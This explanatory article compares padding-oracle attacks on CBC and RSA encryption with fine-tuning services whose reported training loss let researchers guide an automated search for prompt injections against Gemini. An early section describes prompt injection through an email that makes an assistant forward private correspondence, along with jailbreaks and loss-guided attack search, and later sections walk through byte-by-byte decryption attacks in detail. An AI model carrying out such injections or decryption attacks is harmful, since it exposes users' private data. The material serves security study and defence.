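# Padding-oracle attacks as a model for fine-tuning services that reveal loss values

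## What do a padding check and a training loss have in common?

A padding-oracle attack recovers the text of an encrypted message without the key. The attacker sends altered copies of the message to a server that holds the key, and notes which copies the server rejects as badly formed. Vaudenay described the best-known version in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), which showed that enough of these rejections and acceptances reveal the whole message. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of leak, in a Google service that trained language models on developers' own examples and reported the training loss at each step. The researchers used those loss values to guide an automated search for hostile prompts.

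Many ciphers accept only blocks of a fixed size, so the sender fills up the last block of a message with extra bytes, called padding, according to a fixed rule. The server decrypts the message, checks that the padding follows the rule and strips it off. If the check fails, the server usually returns an error, which is reasonable because an honest sender wants to know that a message arrived damaged. But the sender can also learn something about the decrypted text from the error, and the sender may be an attacker who intercepted the message.

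A fine-tuning service reports loss for an equally ordinary reason. A company that wants a language model to answer customers in its house style uploads sample questions with the answers it would like. The vendor trains the model on them and regularly reports the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model is to produce those answers. Without such a measure, the company could not tell whether the training was working. An attacker can upload examples too, and the reported loss then applies to whatever text the attacker chose.

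Cryptographers use the word *oracle* for a system that responds to queries chosen by an attacker, even if each response reveals very little. A *padding oracle* reveals whether a decrypted message has correctly formed padding. *Exploiting Noisy Oracles with Bayesian Inference* (Sohl, 2023), written for the security firm NCC Group, treats oracles as abstract sources of information. In principle, it doesn't matter whether the information leaks through a detailed error message, a difference in response time, or something else. This generality makes it tempting to apply the idea outside cryptography.

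An *adaptive query* is a question that the attacker chooses based on earlier answers, as a player does in twenty questions. A non-adaptive attacker writes the whole list of questions beforehand. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) ran both kinds of attack on seven language models, and the non-adaptive attacks needed far more queries. Revealing the model's internal scores did not help the non-adaptive attacker, because the procedure did not use them.

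A *side channel* leaks information through a by-product of a system's work rather than through its intended output. Vaudenay applies the term to the padding error. The standard he examined did not clearly define decryption or how a receiver should handle bad padding, and he noted that even a receiver that sends no error reveals that the padding was bad, because it does not process the message. A training loss fits the term less well, because the vendor reports it on purpose to the people who asked for it, and only an attacker's use of it is unforeseen.

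### CBC encryption and its padding

The padding attack depends on XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bit strings position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110. XORing a string with the same second string twice restores the original, so a ⊕ b ⊕ b = a.

A *block cipher* uses a secret key to scramble fixed-size blocks reversibly. Each input block goes to exactly one output block, and nobody without the key can work out which. C denotes the scrambling and C⁻¹ its reverse. Vaudenay works with eight-byte blocks, while AES, a more recent cipher, has sixteen-byte blocks.

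Most messages are longer than that, and encrypting each block separately would turn identical blocks of plaintext into identical blocks of ciphertext, which an eavesdropper could spot. *Cipher block chaining*, or CBC, avoids this by mixing each plaintext block with the ciphertext block before it:

yᵢ = C(yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th block of plaintext and yᵢ the i-th block of ciphertext. The first block has no predecessor, so an extra block, the initialisation vector, takes that place. The decryption rule follows in two steps. Applying C⁻¹ to both sides leaves yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ on the right, and a further XOR with yᵢ₋₁ cancels the unwanted term:

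xᵢ = C⁻¹(yᵢ) ⊕ yᵢ₋₁

A plaintext block equals the decrypted block, C⁻¹(yᵢ), XOR the previous ciphertext block, yᵢ₋₁. An eavesdropper cannot compute C⁻¹(yᵢ) without the key, but can read yᵢ₋₁ from the network. Anyone who can send messages to the server can also replace yᵢ₋₁.

The padding rule that Vaudenay studied adds n bytes, each with the value n, where n is between 1 and the block length. HELLO takes up five bytes of an eight-byte block, so the sender adds 3, 3, 3. A message that already fills its last block gets another block of eight 8s, so that the receiver always has something to remove. Padding is correct if the last block ends in 1, or in 2, 2, or in 3, 3, 3, and so on up to the block length. Random bytes pass this test about once in 255 tries, nearly always because the last byte is 1.

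CBC also has a weakness called *malleability*, which means that a change to the encrypted text causes a predictable change in the decrypted text. Suppose an attacker intercepts a payment order for the amount 100 and knows where in the message the amount appears. In ASCII, the character 1 is 00110001 and the character 9 is 00111001, a difference of one bit. If the attacker flips that bit at the same position in the previous ciphertext block, the same bit flips in the decrypted amount, and the server reads 900. The previous block itself decrypts to gibberish, however, because C⁻¹ scrambles any change to its input.

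Malleability alone lets an attacker alter a message but not read it. The attack combines malleability with a padding check, which reveals one bit of information about the altered text.

CBC provides secrecy but not resistance to tampering. According to slides from a 2023 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, it is secure against an attacker who chooses plaintexts and sees them encrypted. For security against an attacker who chooses ciphertexts, the slides list other modes, including some that attach an authentication code to the message. Encryption that rejects any altered message before its contents are interpreted is called *authenticated encryption*. In its decision to revise the standard that contains CBC, NIST states that the modes offering only confidentiality have security vulnerabilities.

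### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each roughly a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *closed model* is one whose weights users cannot access.

To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The *log-probability* of a token or text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The *loss* on a target text of m tokens is the negative sum of their log-probabilities:

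loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

If the model gives the two tokens of a target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the pair has a probability of 1/8 and the loss is ln 8, about 2.08. If a different prompt raises the second probability to 0.5, the loss falls to ln 4, about 1.39. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target. The loss can therefore fall as a target becomes more likely, even while the model still answers with other text.

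Usage varies between sources. Labunets and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for "logprobs", so their "logprobs" are the loss as defined above. Some interfaces report the average per token, which would be 1.04 for the pair in the example, instead of the sum.

Training is a search for weights that make the loss small over a large collection of examples. *Fine-tuning* continues this search on a smaller collection chosen for some purpose, and a *fine-tuning service* is a vendor's interface that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have offered one. The service that Labunets and colleagues examined accepted a list of paired inputs and outputs, let the customer choose a few settings, and returned the training loss at every step. The settings included the size of the *batch*, which is the group of examples that the service processes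 before it adjusts the weights, and the *learning rate*, which governs how large the adjustment is.

Google did not document how it calculated the reported loss, so the researchers call the values "loss-like" and treat them as a *proxy signal*, a measurable substitute for the quantity of interest. Here, that quantity is the probability that the unmodified model produces a particular text.

### Hostile prompts and levels of access

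*Prompt injection* makes a model follow an outsider's instructions by placing them in material the model reads. Labunets and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker sends the user an unsolicited message containing hidden instructions. When the user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email, it follows those instructions and forwards private correspondence to the attacker. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and uses a prompt to get the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as harassment.

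*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) divides the field differently. It defines prompt injection as any case in which a model carries out a substitute task in place of its original one, even if the user supplied the substitute. For example, a model that should summarise a book writes a recipe for red berries cheesecake instead. Under this definition, a jailbreak is an injection that aims at harmful output. The paper calls an injection direct if it arrives in the user's own message, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, an email or a document. The attacks on Gemini were indirect. For a comparison with cryptography, dividing attacks by who the attacker is seems more useful, because a padding-oracle attacker is also typically a third party who interferes between an honest sender and an honest receiver.

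How an attacker searches for such a text depends on what the model's owner reveals. With whitebox access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the loss. Graybox access provides scores, such as log-probabilities, but no weights, and blackbox access provides only the text that the model writes. Some vendors of closed models had already stopped returning log-probabilities with a model's answers. Others returned them for only a few of the most likely tokens, which according to Labunets and colleagues is too little to guide a search effectively. The fine-tuning service gave attackers scores again, in the form of training losses.

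### The comparison

Set next to each other, the two cases line up as follows.

| | Padding check | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | An altered ciphertext | A prompt paired with a target text |
| What comes back | Valid or invalid | A number |
| What stays hidden | The key | The model's weights |
| What the attacker wants | The plaintext of an existing message | A prompt that makes the model produce the target |

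Labunets and colleagues describe their finding as a conflict between usefulness and security and never mention padding oracles. No published author seems to have drawn the comparison. Kaneko and Baldwin come closest. They treat everything a language model reveals, whether answers, scores or visible reasoning, as a signal that carries a certain number of bits per query, and ask how many queries an attack then needs. They name twenty-question games and active learning as forerunners. Serpa and colleagues use some of the same vocabulary when they report a behaviour in one Xiaomi model that might serve as an "extraction oracle".

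The logic that turns tiny answers into a decrypted message also explains, in a loose sense, a search guided by loss, since both attackers repeat easy queries and accumulate what they learn. Sohl (2021), in *Cryptopals*, a tutorial on the CBC attack, concludes from padding oracles that even a small leak can lead to full recovery of the plaintext. Few people in security would be surprised to see small leaks add up elsewhere.

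The stricter sense is harder to satisfy. A padding-oracle attacker knows beforehand how to interpret each answer, because the decryption rule ties every change in the ciphertext to a definite change in the plaintext. Language models have no obvious counterpart to that rule. Replacing one token in a prompt may shift the probability of every token in the target, by amounts that nobody can calculate without the weights. The padding-oracle attacker also recovers a single plaintext that already exists, whereas someone attacking a language model has to search for a hostile prompt, and many different prompts might work, or none. Cryptographers can say how many queries a padding-oracle attack requires and which repairs will prevent it, but those results apply to fine-tuning services only to the extent that the likeness holds in this stricter sense.

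## How does one bit about padding decrypt a message?

Under the CBC decryption rule, an eavesdropper who knew C⁻¹(y) for a ciphertext block y could read the plaintext at once. In Vaudenay's attack, the attacker finds C⁻¹(y) without the key by sending the server messages that contain y and noting which have correct padding.

Each of these messages has two blocks. The second block is y, copied from the intercepted traffic, and the first is a block r that the attacker makes up. The server decrypts the pair like any other CBC message, so y comes out as

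C⁻¹(y) ⊕ r

and the server checks whether this result ends in correct padding. The attacker cannot see the result but, because CBC is malleable, can steer it byte by byte through r. The gibberish that r itself decrypts to does no harm, since the padding check concerns only the end of the message.

The attack exploits the code that handles decryption, so it works on any CBC block, and y need not have contained padding originally. Cryptopals' *The CBC padding oracle*, the exercise that Sohl's tutorial solves, warns learners against assuming otherwise. An attacker can make a block from the middle of a long letter the last block by sending it last.

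### The last byte

The attacker fills r with random bytes and sends r and y to the server. If the server rejects the message, the attacker changes the last byte of r and tries again, working through the 256 possible values. Exactly one of them turns the last byte of the result into 1, and a final 1 is correct padding whatever comes before it. An acceptance therefore nearly always means that

(last byte of C⁻¹(y)) ⊕ (last byte of r) = 1

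and the attacker knows r, so the last byte of C⁻¹(y) follows.

This example uses hexadecimal, which writes a byte as two digits from 0 to F, so 00 is zero and FF is 255. Suppose the attacker counts the last byte of r up from 00, and the server first accepts at 3D, the 62nd value. The last byte of C⁻¹(y) is then 3D ⊕ 01 = 3C, or in binary, 00111101 ⊕ 00000001 = 00111100.

The attacker no longer needs the made-up block r for this byte. The last byte of the plaintext is 3C XORed with the last byte of the block that came before y in the intercepted message. If that byte is 54, the plaintext byte is 3C ⊕ 54 = 68, which is the letter h in ASCII.

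An acceptance could also mean that the result ended in 02 02 or 03 03 03. Black and Urtubia, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, put the chance that a random result ends in 01 at 1 in 2⁸, against 1 in 2¹⁶ for 02 02 and 1 in 2²⁴ for 03 03 03. If the second-last byte of the result is already 02, the check accepts both 01 and 02 as the last byte, and the attacker may find 02 first and mistake it for 01. That should happen only about once in 500 blocks, but a wrong last byte would invalidate every later step.

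One extra query settles the matter. Vaudenay, in *CBC Padding*, the first version of the paper, has the attacker change the second-last byte of r, leave the last byte alone and ask again. If the result ended in 01, the second-last byte was not part of the padding, and the server accepts again. If the result ended in 02 02 or something longer, the change has broken the padding, and the server rejects the message. In Sohl's version the attacker then simply carries on to the next value of the last byte. (The acknowledgements in the first version thank Vaudenay's students for having found the attack during an examination. In the published version, he thanks them for having suffered on it as an examination topic.)

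The published version can recover more than one byte from an accidental match. The attacker changes the first byte of r and queries the oracle, then restores that byte and changes the second, and so on towards the end of the block. The first rejection shows where the padding begins. If the padding is n bytes long, the attacker learns the last n bytes of C⁻¹(y) at once by XORing each of the last n bytes of r with n. In the usual case, where the padding is a single 01, this test takes seven extra queries for an eight-byte block.

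### The rest of the message

To find the second-last byte, the attacker aims for the padding 02 02. The last byte of C⁻¹(y) is 3C, so setting the last byte of r to 3C ⊕ 02 = 3E makes the result end in 02, and changing the other bytes of r doesn't affect this. The attacker then tries values for the second-last byte of r until the server accepts, which happens only when the second-last byte of the result is also 02. Valid padding that ends in 02 is always two bytes long, so this step needs no test for accidental matches.

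Suppose the server accepts when the second-last byte of r is A5, and the byte at that position in the real previous block is D3. The two steps then look like this:

| | Last byte | Second-last byte |
|---|---|---|
| Byte of r when the server accepts | 3D | A5 |
| Padding value the attacker aimed at | 01 | 02 |
| Byte of C⁻¹(y) | 3D ⊕ 01 = 3C | A5 ⊕ 02 = A7 |
| Byte of the real previous block | 54 | D3 |
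| Byte of plaintext | 3C ⊕ 54 = 68, "h" | A7 ⊕ D3 = 74, "t" |

The plaintext block ends in "th". For the third-last byte, the attacker aims for 03 03 03 and sets the last two bytes of r to A7 ⊕ 03 = A4 and 3C ⊕ 03 = 3F. The attacker continues leftwards until the whole result is padding, which is eight 08s in an eight-byte block or sixteen 10s in a sixteen-byte block (10 is hexadecimal for sixteen).

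At that point the attacker knows every byte of C⁻¹(y), and XORing it with the real previous block gives the plaintext. Sohl notes that the attacker can also use C⁻¹(y) to choose a preceding block that makes y decrypt to any text.

To decrypt a whole message, the attacker repeats the procedure for each block, in any order, since the searches are independent. To recover the first plaintext block, the attacker also needs the initialisation vector, which senders commonly transmit with the ciphertext. If the vector is secret, the attacker learns only the XOR of that block and the vector. The attacker can still compute the XOR of the first plaintext blocks of two messages that share a vector.

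The attack works regardless of the server's other behaviour. The textbook chapter *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* (Rosulek, 2021) concludes that a web server "might as well be leaking everything" if it leaks this one bit on ciphertexts the attacker chooses.

### The number of queries

The cost follows from the search for a single byte. Let W be the number of values a byte can take, which is 256, and b the number of bytes in a block. The correct value is equally likely to come anywhere in the attacker's list, so on average the attacker finds it about halfway through, after W/2 = 128 queries. A block has b bytes, which makes

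b × W/2 queries per block

on average, and a message of N blocks takes N times as many. For the eight-byte blocks in Vaudenay's paper this comes to 8 × 128 = 1,024 queries per block. For the sixteen-byte blocks of AES it is 16 × 128 = 2,048. Even an attacker with the worst possible luck needs only 256 queries per byte, or 4,096 for an AES block, plus the odd query to rule out longer padding.

Measured query counts agree fairly well with the formula. *Padding Oracle Attack on AES CBC Encrypted Web Session Cookies*, a student project at the Institut Teknologi Bandung, reports tests on a small purpose-built web server that kept login data in an encrypted cookie and returned different errors for bad padding and bad contents. All 35 trials recovered the plaintext. The median was 4,763.5 queries for two blocks, compared with a predicted 4,096, and 31,822 for sixteen blocks, compared with a predicted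 32,768.

The sixteen-block attack took about a second because the attacker and server ran on the same machine. Over a network, the attacker spends most of the time waiting for replies. With a modelled delay of five milliseconds per query, the median time for four blocks rose from 0.284 to 42.94 seconds. The attack still took under a minute, but this server answered every query reliably and set no limit on errors.

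Black and Urtubia found a shortcut for the block that contains the message's own padding. The attacker starts with the genuine previous block, which the server will accept, and changes one byte near the middle. The server rejects the result if the change affects the padding and accepts it if the change affects only the text. Each answer halves the range in which the padding can begin, so three queries find its length in an eight-byte block and four in a sixteen-byte block. The attacker then knows the padding bytes without searching for them. If all padding lengths are equally likely, this roughly halves the number of queries needed for that block. It doesn't help with earlier blocks, so only short messages benefit much.

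### Why the costs add

A sixteen-byte block can take 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the server could only confirm or deny a guess at the whole block, the attacker would have to try half of them on average. No computer could do that, but the padding attack needs only 2,048 queries.

The attack needs relatively few guesses because it tests each byte separately. Only the last byte determines whether the result ends in 01. Once the attacker has fixed the last byte at 02, only the second-last byte determines whether the result ends in 02 02. The attacker works through all sixteen bytes this way, with at most 256 guesses for each, or 16 × 256 in total. Guessing the whole block at once could take up to 256^16 guesses, because all sixteen bytes would have to be right together.

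Programmers had seen this effect long before Vaudenay. Lampson's *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983) describes a flaw in Tenex, an early operating system that compared passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. A user could place a guess in memory so that its first character was the last on a page and the next page did not exist. If the first character was wrong, Tenex reported a bad password. If it was right, Tenex tried to read the second character and reported a reference to a missing page. The user then shifted the guess by one place to test the second character.

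With 128 possible characters, a password of length n took about 64n tries instead of 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of 2⁵⁵. Tenex imposed a three-second delay after each wrong password to slow guessing. At that rate, the attack on an eight-character password takes under half an hour, while plain guessing would take more than three billion years. The delay was a sound defence against somebody who had to guess the whole password at once, but it was nearly worthless when each character could be guessed separately.

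A different padding rule can remove the separability, even though the server still leaks one bit per query and CBC is just as malleable. Under one common rule, the sender adds a single 1 bit and then as many 0 bits as the block needs, so the only incorrect last block is all zeros. Nearly every query therefore gets the answer "valid", and to get an "invalid" the attacker has to choose r equal to C⁻¹(y) in every byte. Black and Urtubia calculate that this takes 2^(8b−1) guesses on average if the plaintext is random, or 2¹²⁷ for an AES block.

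Vaudenay had included this rule in a short list of alternatives and written that a similar attack obviously holds. He was right about the version that works in whole bytes. If the receiver requires the padding to be the byte 80 followed by bytes of 00, the attacker can again work through the block one byte at a time. But Black and Urtubia's calculation shows that no efficient decryption of this kind exists for the version that works in bits. The two versions produce identical padding on any message made of whole bytes, and differ only in what the receiver rejects.

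Even under the bitwise rule, an attacker who suspects that a block holds one of a few hundred standard greetings or document headers can still test each of them with a single query. Black and Urtubia consider this a realistic danger, since letters and structured files contain many predictable passages. But the attacker can no longer build up an unknown text from nothing.

### What stays hidden

The padding attack gives the attacker C⁻¹(y) for each block y sent to the server, but not the key. These results do not help decrypt any other block, so a new message takes as many queries as the last one, and if the server stops answering, the attacker can read nothing further. The block cipher remains unbroken. Vaudenay concludes that a standard can be insecure even though its cipher is sound, so analysts have to examine the cipher together with the protocol around it.

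He found one exception, in a proposed variant of CBC called HCBC. The sender passes the previous ciphertext block through a function H before XORing it with the plaintext. H depends on a secret K₁, which is part of the key, and one choice for H is multiplication by K₁ in a finite field. If the server accepts two different blocks r and r′ in front of the same y, then H(r) and H(r′) very probably end in the same byte, so the last byte of K₁ × (r ⊕ r′) is zero. With enough such pairs, the attacker can work out K₁ and then decrypt messages much as in ordinary CBC.

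HCBC's designers presented it as secure against an attacker who chooses plaintexts. Vaudenay points out that his attack doesn't contradict their result, because their definition of security gave the attacker no padding oracle. HCBC's added secret made the outcome worse than in ordinary CBC, where the attack doesn't reveal the key.

### The protocols of 2002

Vaudenay checked which of the main internet security protocols of the time acted as padding oracles. He wrote that suitable settings could and did prevent the attack in most cases, but that the standards did not specify those settings carefully, and he wanted to warn users about the bad ones.

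The clearest case was WTLS, which protected web traffic on early mobile phones. It provided the oracle the attack requires, because it sent padding errors as unencrypted warnings and usually kept the session open afterwards. Sessions stayed open because setting up a new one strained a phone's weak processor. Some implementations capped the number of errors per session, though the standard did not provide for this. Phone networks also usually added their own encryption, which an attacker would have had to get past first.

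IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, sent no error. A receiver discarded a badly padded message and logged the failure. Since silence can also reveal bad padding, Vaudenay concluded that the attack might apply. IPsec also offered an authentication check that would stop the attack if the receiver ran it before checking the padding. Most users switched authentication on, but the standard didn't require it.

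Authentication was also optional in SSH2, which is used for logging in to remote machines. When it was turned on, the receiver checked that the message was genuine before checking the padding, which blocked the attack. Without authentication, the attack recovered only the last byte of each block, because SSH2 filled its padding with random bytes except for the final one, which gave the padding's length. The attacker had no rule for testing the earlier bytes.

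SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, the protocols that secured web pages, attached an authentication code to each message. This did not prevent the attack, because the sender computed the code before adding the padding, so the receiver had to process the padding before it could verify the code. In TLS 1.0, the server limited the attack by ending the session at the first padding error. An attacker with one try has a 1 in 256 chance of getting the last byte of a block, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the last two.

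SSL 3.0 returned the same error for bad padding as for a bad authentication code, and Vaudenay said it was debatable whether an attacker could tell the two apart. Two decades later, a review for NIST, *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023), listed both SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 as vulnerable to his attack.

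## How many answers does an attacker need?

The CBC attack takes about 128 queries per byte, because the attacker has to hit one value in 256. Other padding oracles give the useful answer much more or much less often, which changes the number of queries needed. The difference can be large, as two attacks on RSA, a public-key cipher, show. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, described in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*, takes about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key. Manger's 2001 attack, described in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, takes about 1,100.

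### Multiplying a hidden message

RSA treats a message as a large number m. The public key consists of a modulus n and an exponent e, and the private key is another exponent, d. Encryption and decryption both raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after division by n, which mathematicians write as "mod n":

c = mᵉ mod n  and  m = cᵈ mod n

Plain RSA is malleable, like CBC. Anyone can compute sᵉ for a number s, since e is public. If the attacker multiplies the ciphertext by sᵉ, the server's decryption gives

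(c × sᵉ)ᵈ = m × s mod n

so the attacker can multiply the hidden message by any chosen factor.

PKCS #1, the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, puts the padding before the data. A padded message has as many bytes as the modulus and consists of 00, 02, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 00, and then the data. The first bytes of a number are its most significant digits, so a message that begins with 00 02 lies in a narrow range. If the modulus has k bytes and B stands for 2^(8(k−2)), the range runs from 2B up to 3B.

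As a small decimal example, let n be 1,000,000 (a real modulus is a product of two primes and has hundreds of digits), and suppose the server accepts any six-digit number that begins with 02, from 020,000 to 029,999. The hidden message is 023,456. The attacker knows only that it is correctly padded, which leaves 10,000 candidates.

The attacker asks about m × 34, m × 35 and so on, because smaller multiples overshoot the accepted range without passing n. The server rejects 95 of them in a row and then accepts m × 129. The attacker then knows that m × 129 is between 20,000 and 29,999 more than some multiple of a million. Given the range of m, that multiple can only be 3,000,000, so m × 129 lies between 3,020,000 and 3,029,999. Dividing by 129 puts m between 23,411 and 23,488, so this one acceptance has cut the number of candidates from 10,000 to 78.

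The attacker can now calculate which multipliers are likely to put the product just above a multiple of a million. Using Bleichenbacher's rule, the attacker tries 299, 300 and 342, and the server accepts 342. That leaves 29 candidates, from 23,451 to 23,479. This second acceptance took three queries, compared with 96 for the first.

Real attacks divide their queries in the same uneven way. In *Understanding Bleichenbacher’s CRYPTO'98 Padding Oracle Attack on RSA Encryption*, a tutorial for programmers, Dowad estimates that finding the first multiplier can take 50 to 99 per cent of all queries.

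### Where the million comes from

Bleichenbacher estimated the total number of queries as

3/Pr(P) + 16k/Pr(P|A)

Pr(P) is the probability that a random number satisfies the whole padding rule. Pr(P|A) is the probability that it does so given that it begins with 00 02.

The first term covers the blind searches, each of which takes about 1/Pr(P) queries. Bleichenbacher allowed for three. In the first, the attacker multiplies the ciphertext by random factors until the server accepts it. The attacker may need this search to forge a signature on a text, but not for a captured message. The second search finds the first multiplier. A third is usually needed because, with a real modulus, the first acceptance may leave several separate intervals instead of one.

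The second term counts the queries spent halving the range. The range contains B numbers, so the attacker has to halve it about 8k times to leave one. For each halving, the attacker picks multipliers with about an even chance of producing 00 02, and the rest of the padding must also be correct by chance. Each halving takes about 2/Pr(P|A) queries, and all of them together take about 16k/Pr(P|A).

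For a 1,024-bit modulus, k is 128, and Bleichenbacher set Pr(P) at 0.18 × 2⁻¹⁶. The first term is then about 1.09 million and the second about 11,400, for a total of roughly 2²⁰. The attack became known as the "million message attack". Rescorla (2002), in *Preventing the Million Message Attack on Cryptographic Message Syntax*, points out that no human would read that many messages, so the victim has to be an automated server.

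The estimate is on the high side. Bleichenbacher's formula gives a Pr(P|A) of 0.18 for a 512-bit modulus. In *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, Bardou, Focardi and colleagues (2012) calculated 0.358 for 1,024 bits, which halves both terms of the estimate. When they ran the original algorithm 1,000 times on properly padded messages, it needed 215,982 queries on average, with a median of 163,183. Bleichenbacher's own tests, on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, had taken between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

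The number of queries depends heavily on the length of the modulus. A modulus of 1,017 bits, seven fewer than usual, still fills 128 bytes, but its first byte is 01, so any smaller number begins with 00 or 01. The required 00 at the front then comes up at least half the time, instead of once in 128 to 256 tries. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs only about 2¹³ (8,192) queries at this length, less than a hundredth of the number needed at the usual length.

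The server's strictness matters too. Some of the devices that Bardou and colleagues examined skipped parts of the padding check, so they measured the original algorithm against several versions of it:

| What the server requires after 00 02 | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,625 |
| Eight non-zero bytes, but no 00 later | 39,536 |
| A 00 later, but zeros allowed among the first eight bytes | 159,334 |
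| The full rule | 215,982 |

The requirement for a later 00 byte accounts for most of the difference, since nearly two thirds of random 1,024-bit blocks have no zero byte in the right place. A lax server also accepts smaller multipliers, which leave fewer intervals, so the attacker can often skip a blind search.

A stricter server makes the attack slower. In SSL 3.0 the encrypted data had a fixed length and began with the protocol's version number. Bleichenbacher calculated that a server which also checked the version, and returned the same error for every failure, would accept a random message with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰. The blind searches alone would then take trillions of queries. He thought this made the attack impractical, but he didn't consider it sufficient grounds to call the protocol secure.

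The attacker can also reduce the number of queries to the same server by choosing them better. Bardou and colleagues began by multiplying the message by fractions such as 3/4, which works when the message is divisible by 4. If the server accepts the result, the range of possible messages narrows before the search for the first multiplier begins. Together with a few other improvements, this reduced the average under the full rule to 49,001 queries and the median to 14,501.

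### Manger's attack

The next version of PKCS #1 introduced a padding method called OAEP, partly in response to Bleichenbacher. It masks the message with random-looking bytes and includes an integrity check, so an attacker who alters a ciphertext has practically no chance of producing a valid message. But the standard put a 00 byte in front of the masked block, to keep the number below the modulus, and the receiver checked for this byte before checking integrity. An attacker who can tell which check failed can use the server as an oracle for whether the first byte is 00.

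The standard told implementers to return the same error in both cases, but Manger thought many would still leak the difference through logs or response times. The sender could attach parameters of any length, and many servers would probably process them only after the first byte passed the check. With ten megabytes of parameters, he wrote, an attacker could time the delay "with a wristwatch".

Let L be 2^(8(k−1)), the smallest number whose first byte is not 00. Every valid message is below L, and the oracle reveals whether m × f mod n is below L for any multiplier f the attacker chooses. The attacker starts with f = 2. Since 2m is below 2L, the answer shows whether m is in the lower or upper half of its range. If m is in the lower half, the attacker doubles f and asks again.

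After the first answer of "not below L", the attacker raises the multiplier in small steps until the product passes n and the remainder drops below L again. This takes at most 256 queries, and usually around 100. After that, each multiplier is about twice the previous one and spreads the remaining candidates over a range 2L wide with a boundary in the middle, so either answer eliminates about half of them.

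The halving takes about log₂ L queries, which is 1,016 for a 1,024-bit key. The 100 or so queries in between bring the total to about 1,100, or about 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key. Manger compares this with Bleichenbacher's formula. Both attacks use queries to find a suitable multiplier and to do the halving, but in Manger's attack the search takes about a tenth as many queries as the halving.

Bleichenbacher's attacker can't begin by doubling m. If m lies between 2B and 3B, then 2m lies between 4B and 6B, so the server always rejects it. In Manger's attack, the accepted range starts at zero, so the first question halves the number of candidates.

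### Bits per answer

Information theory makes this comparison exact. An answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers carry more information. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, illustrates this with two guessing games from a textbook by David MacKay. To find a number from 0 to 63, a player can ask six questions that each halve the possibilities, and every answer carries one bit. To find a submarine on a grid of 64 squares, a player must name one square at a time. A hit on the first shot carries 6 bits, but a miss, which is far more likely, carries 0.0227 bits.

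The average information from a yes-or-no question, when "yes" has probability p, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a yes-or-no answer is highest, at one bit, when p is 1/2, and shrinks towards zero as either answer becomes rare. The first shot at the submarine gives 0.12 bits on average. A random query in Bleichenbacher's attack, with Pr(P) at 0.18 × 2⁻¹⁶, gives an average of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits. An acceptance would give about 18 bits, but the attacker gets one only about every 364,000 queries.

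By this measure, the 1.09 million queries in the blind searches reveal at most 60 bits in total. The 11,400 queries used for halving reveal nearly all of the remaining thousand or so bits.

N yes-or-no answers can form at most 2^N different sequences, and the attacker can draw only one conclusion from each. Telling K candidates apart with certainty therefore takes at least log₂ K answers. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't lower this minimum, because the earlier answers determine each later question. If the attacker treats every number below L as possible, the minimum is 1,016 queries, and Manger's attack comes within about a tenth of that. For an AES block, the minimum is 128, and Vaudenay's attack takes sixteen times as many.

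Kaneko and Baldwin give a more general version for an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong and gets I bits from each query:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

The paper's headline result, log₂(1/ε)/I, is simpler, but it fails when answers are always correct. If only two messages are possible and one query distinguishes them, a single answer identifies the message, whereas the formula gives seven for an error rate ε of one per cent. The formula makes more sense for noisy answers, where the attacker has to repeat questions to become confident.

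For an adaptive attacker, I also has to be the most that a query can yield at any stage of the attack. If every query yielded as little as Bleichenbacher's first ones, recovering a message of about a thousand bits would take 18 million queries. The actual attack needs far fewer because each acceptance helps the attacker choose more informative queries. Köpf and Basin model this kind of progress by calculating how much uncertainty about a secret remains after a given number of interactions.

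These bounds count only the information that the answers supply. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs no answers, because a ciphertext and the public key already determine m, and anyone can encrypt a guess and compare the result with the ciphertext. Guessing a whole message this way is infeasible, but Bleichenbacher notes that an attacker who already knows enough of it may be able to find the rest by trying every possibility.

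The bound is only a minimum, and an attack may need far more answers. Under the bitwise padding rule that Black and Urtubia analysed, 128 one-bit answers would in principle be enough to identify an AES block, yet the attacker needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses. RSA allows a short attack because multiplying the ciphertext by sᵉ multiplies the message by exactly s, whatever the message is. The attacker can therefore work out where the boundary between "yes" and "no" will fall among the remaining candidates, and move it towards the middle. If altered ciphertexts decrypted to unrelated numbers, each answer could still carry up to one bit of information, but about those numbers rather than m.

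## Why did padding oracles return after they were fixed?

Most repairs tried to hide the result of the padding check, but the server still decrypted altered messages and checked their padding. For two decades, researchers kept finding new ways to observe the result.

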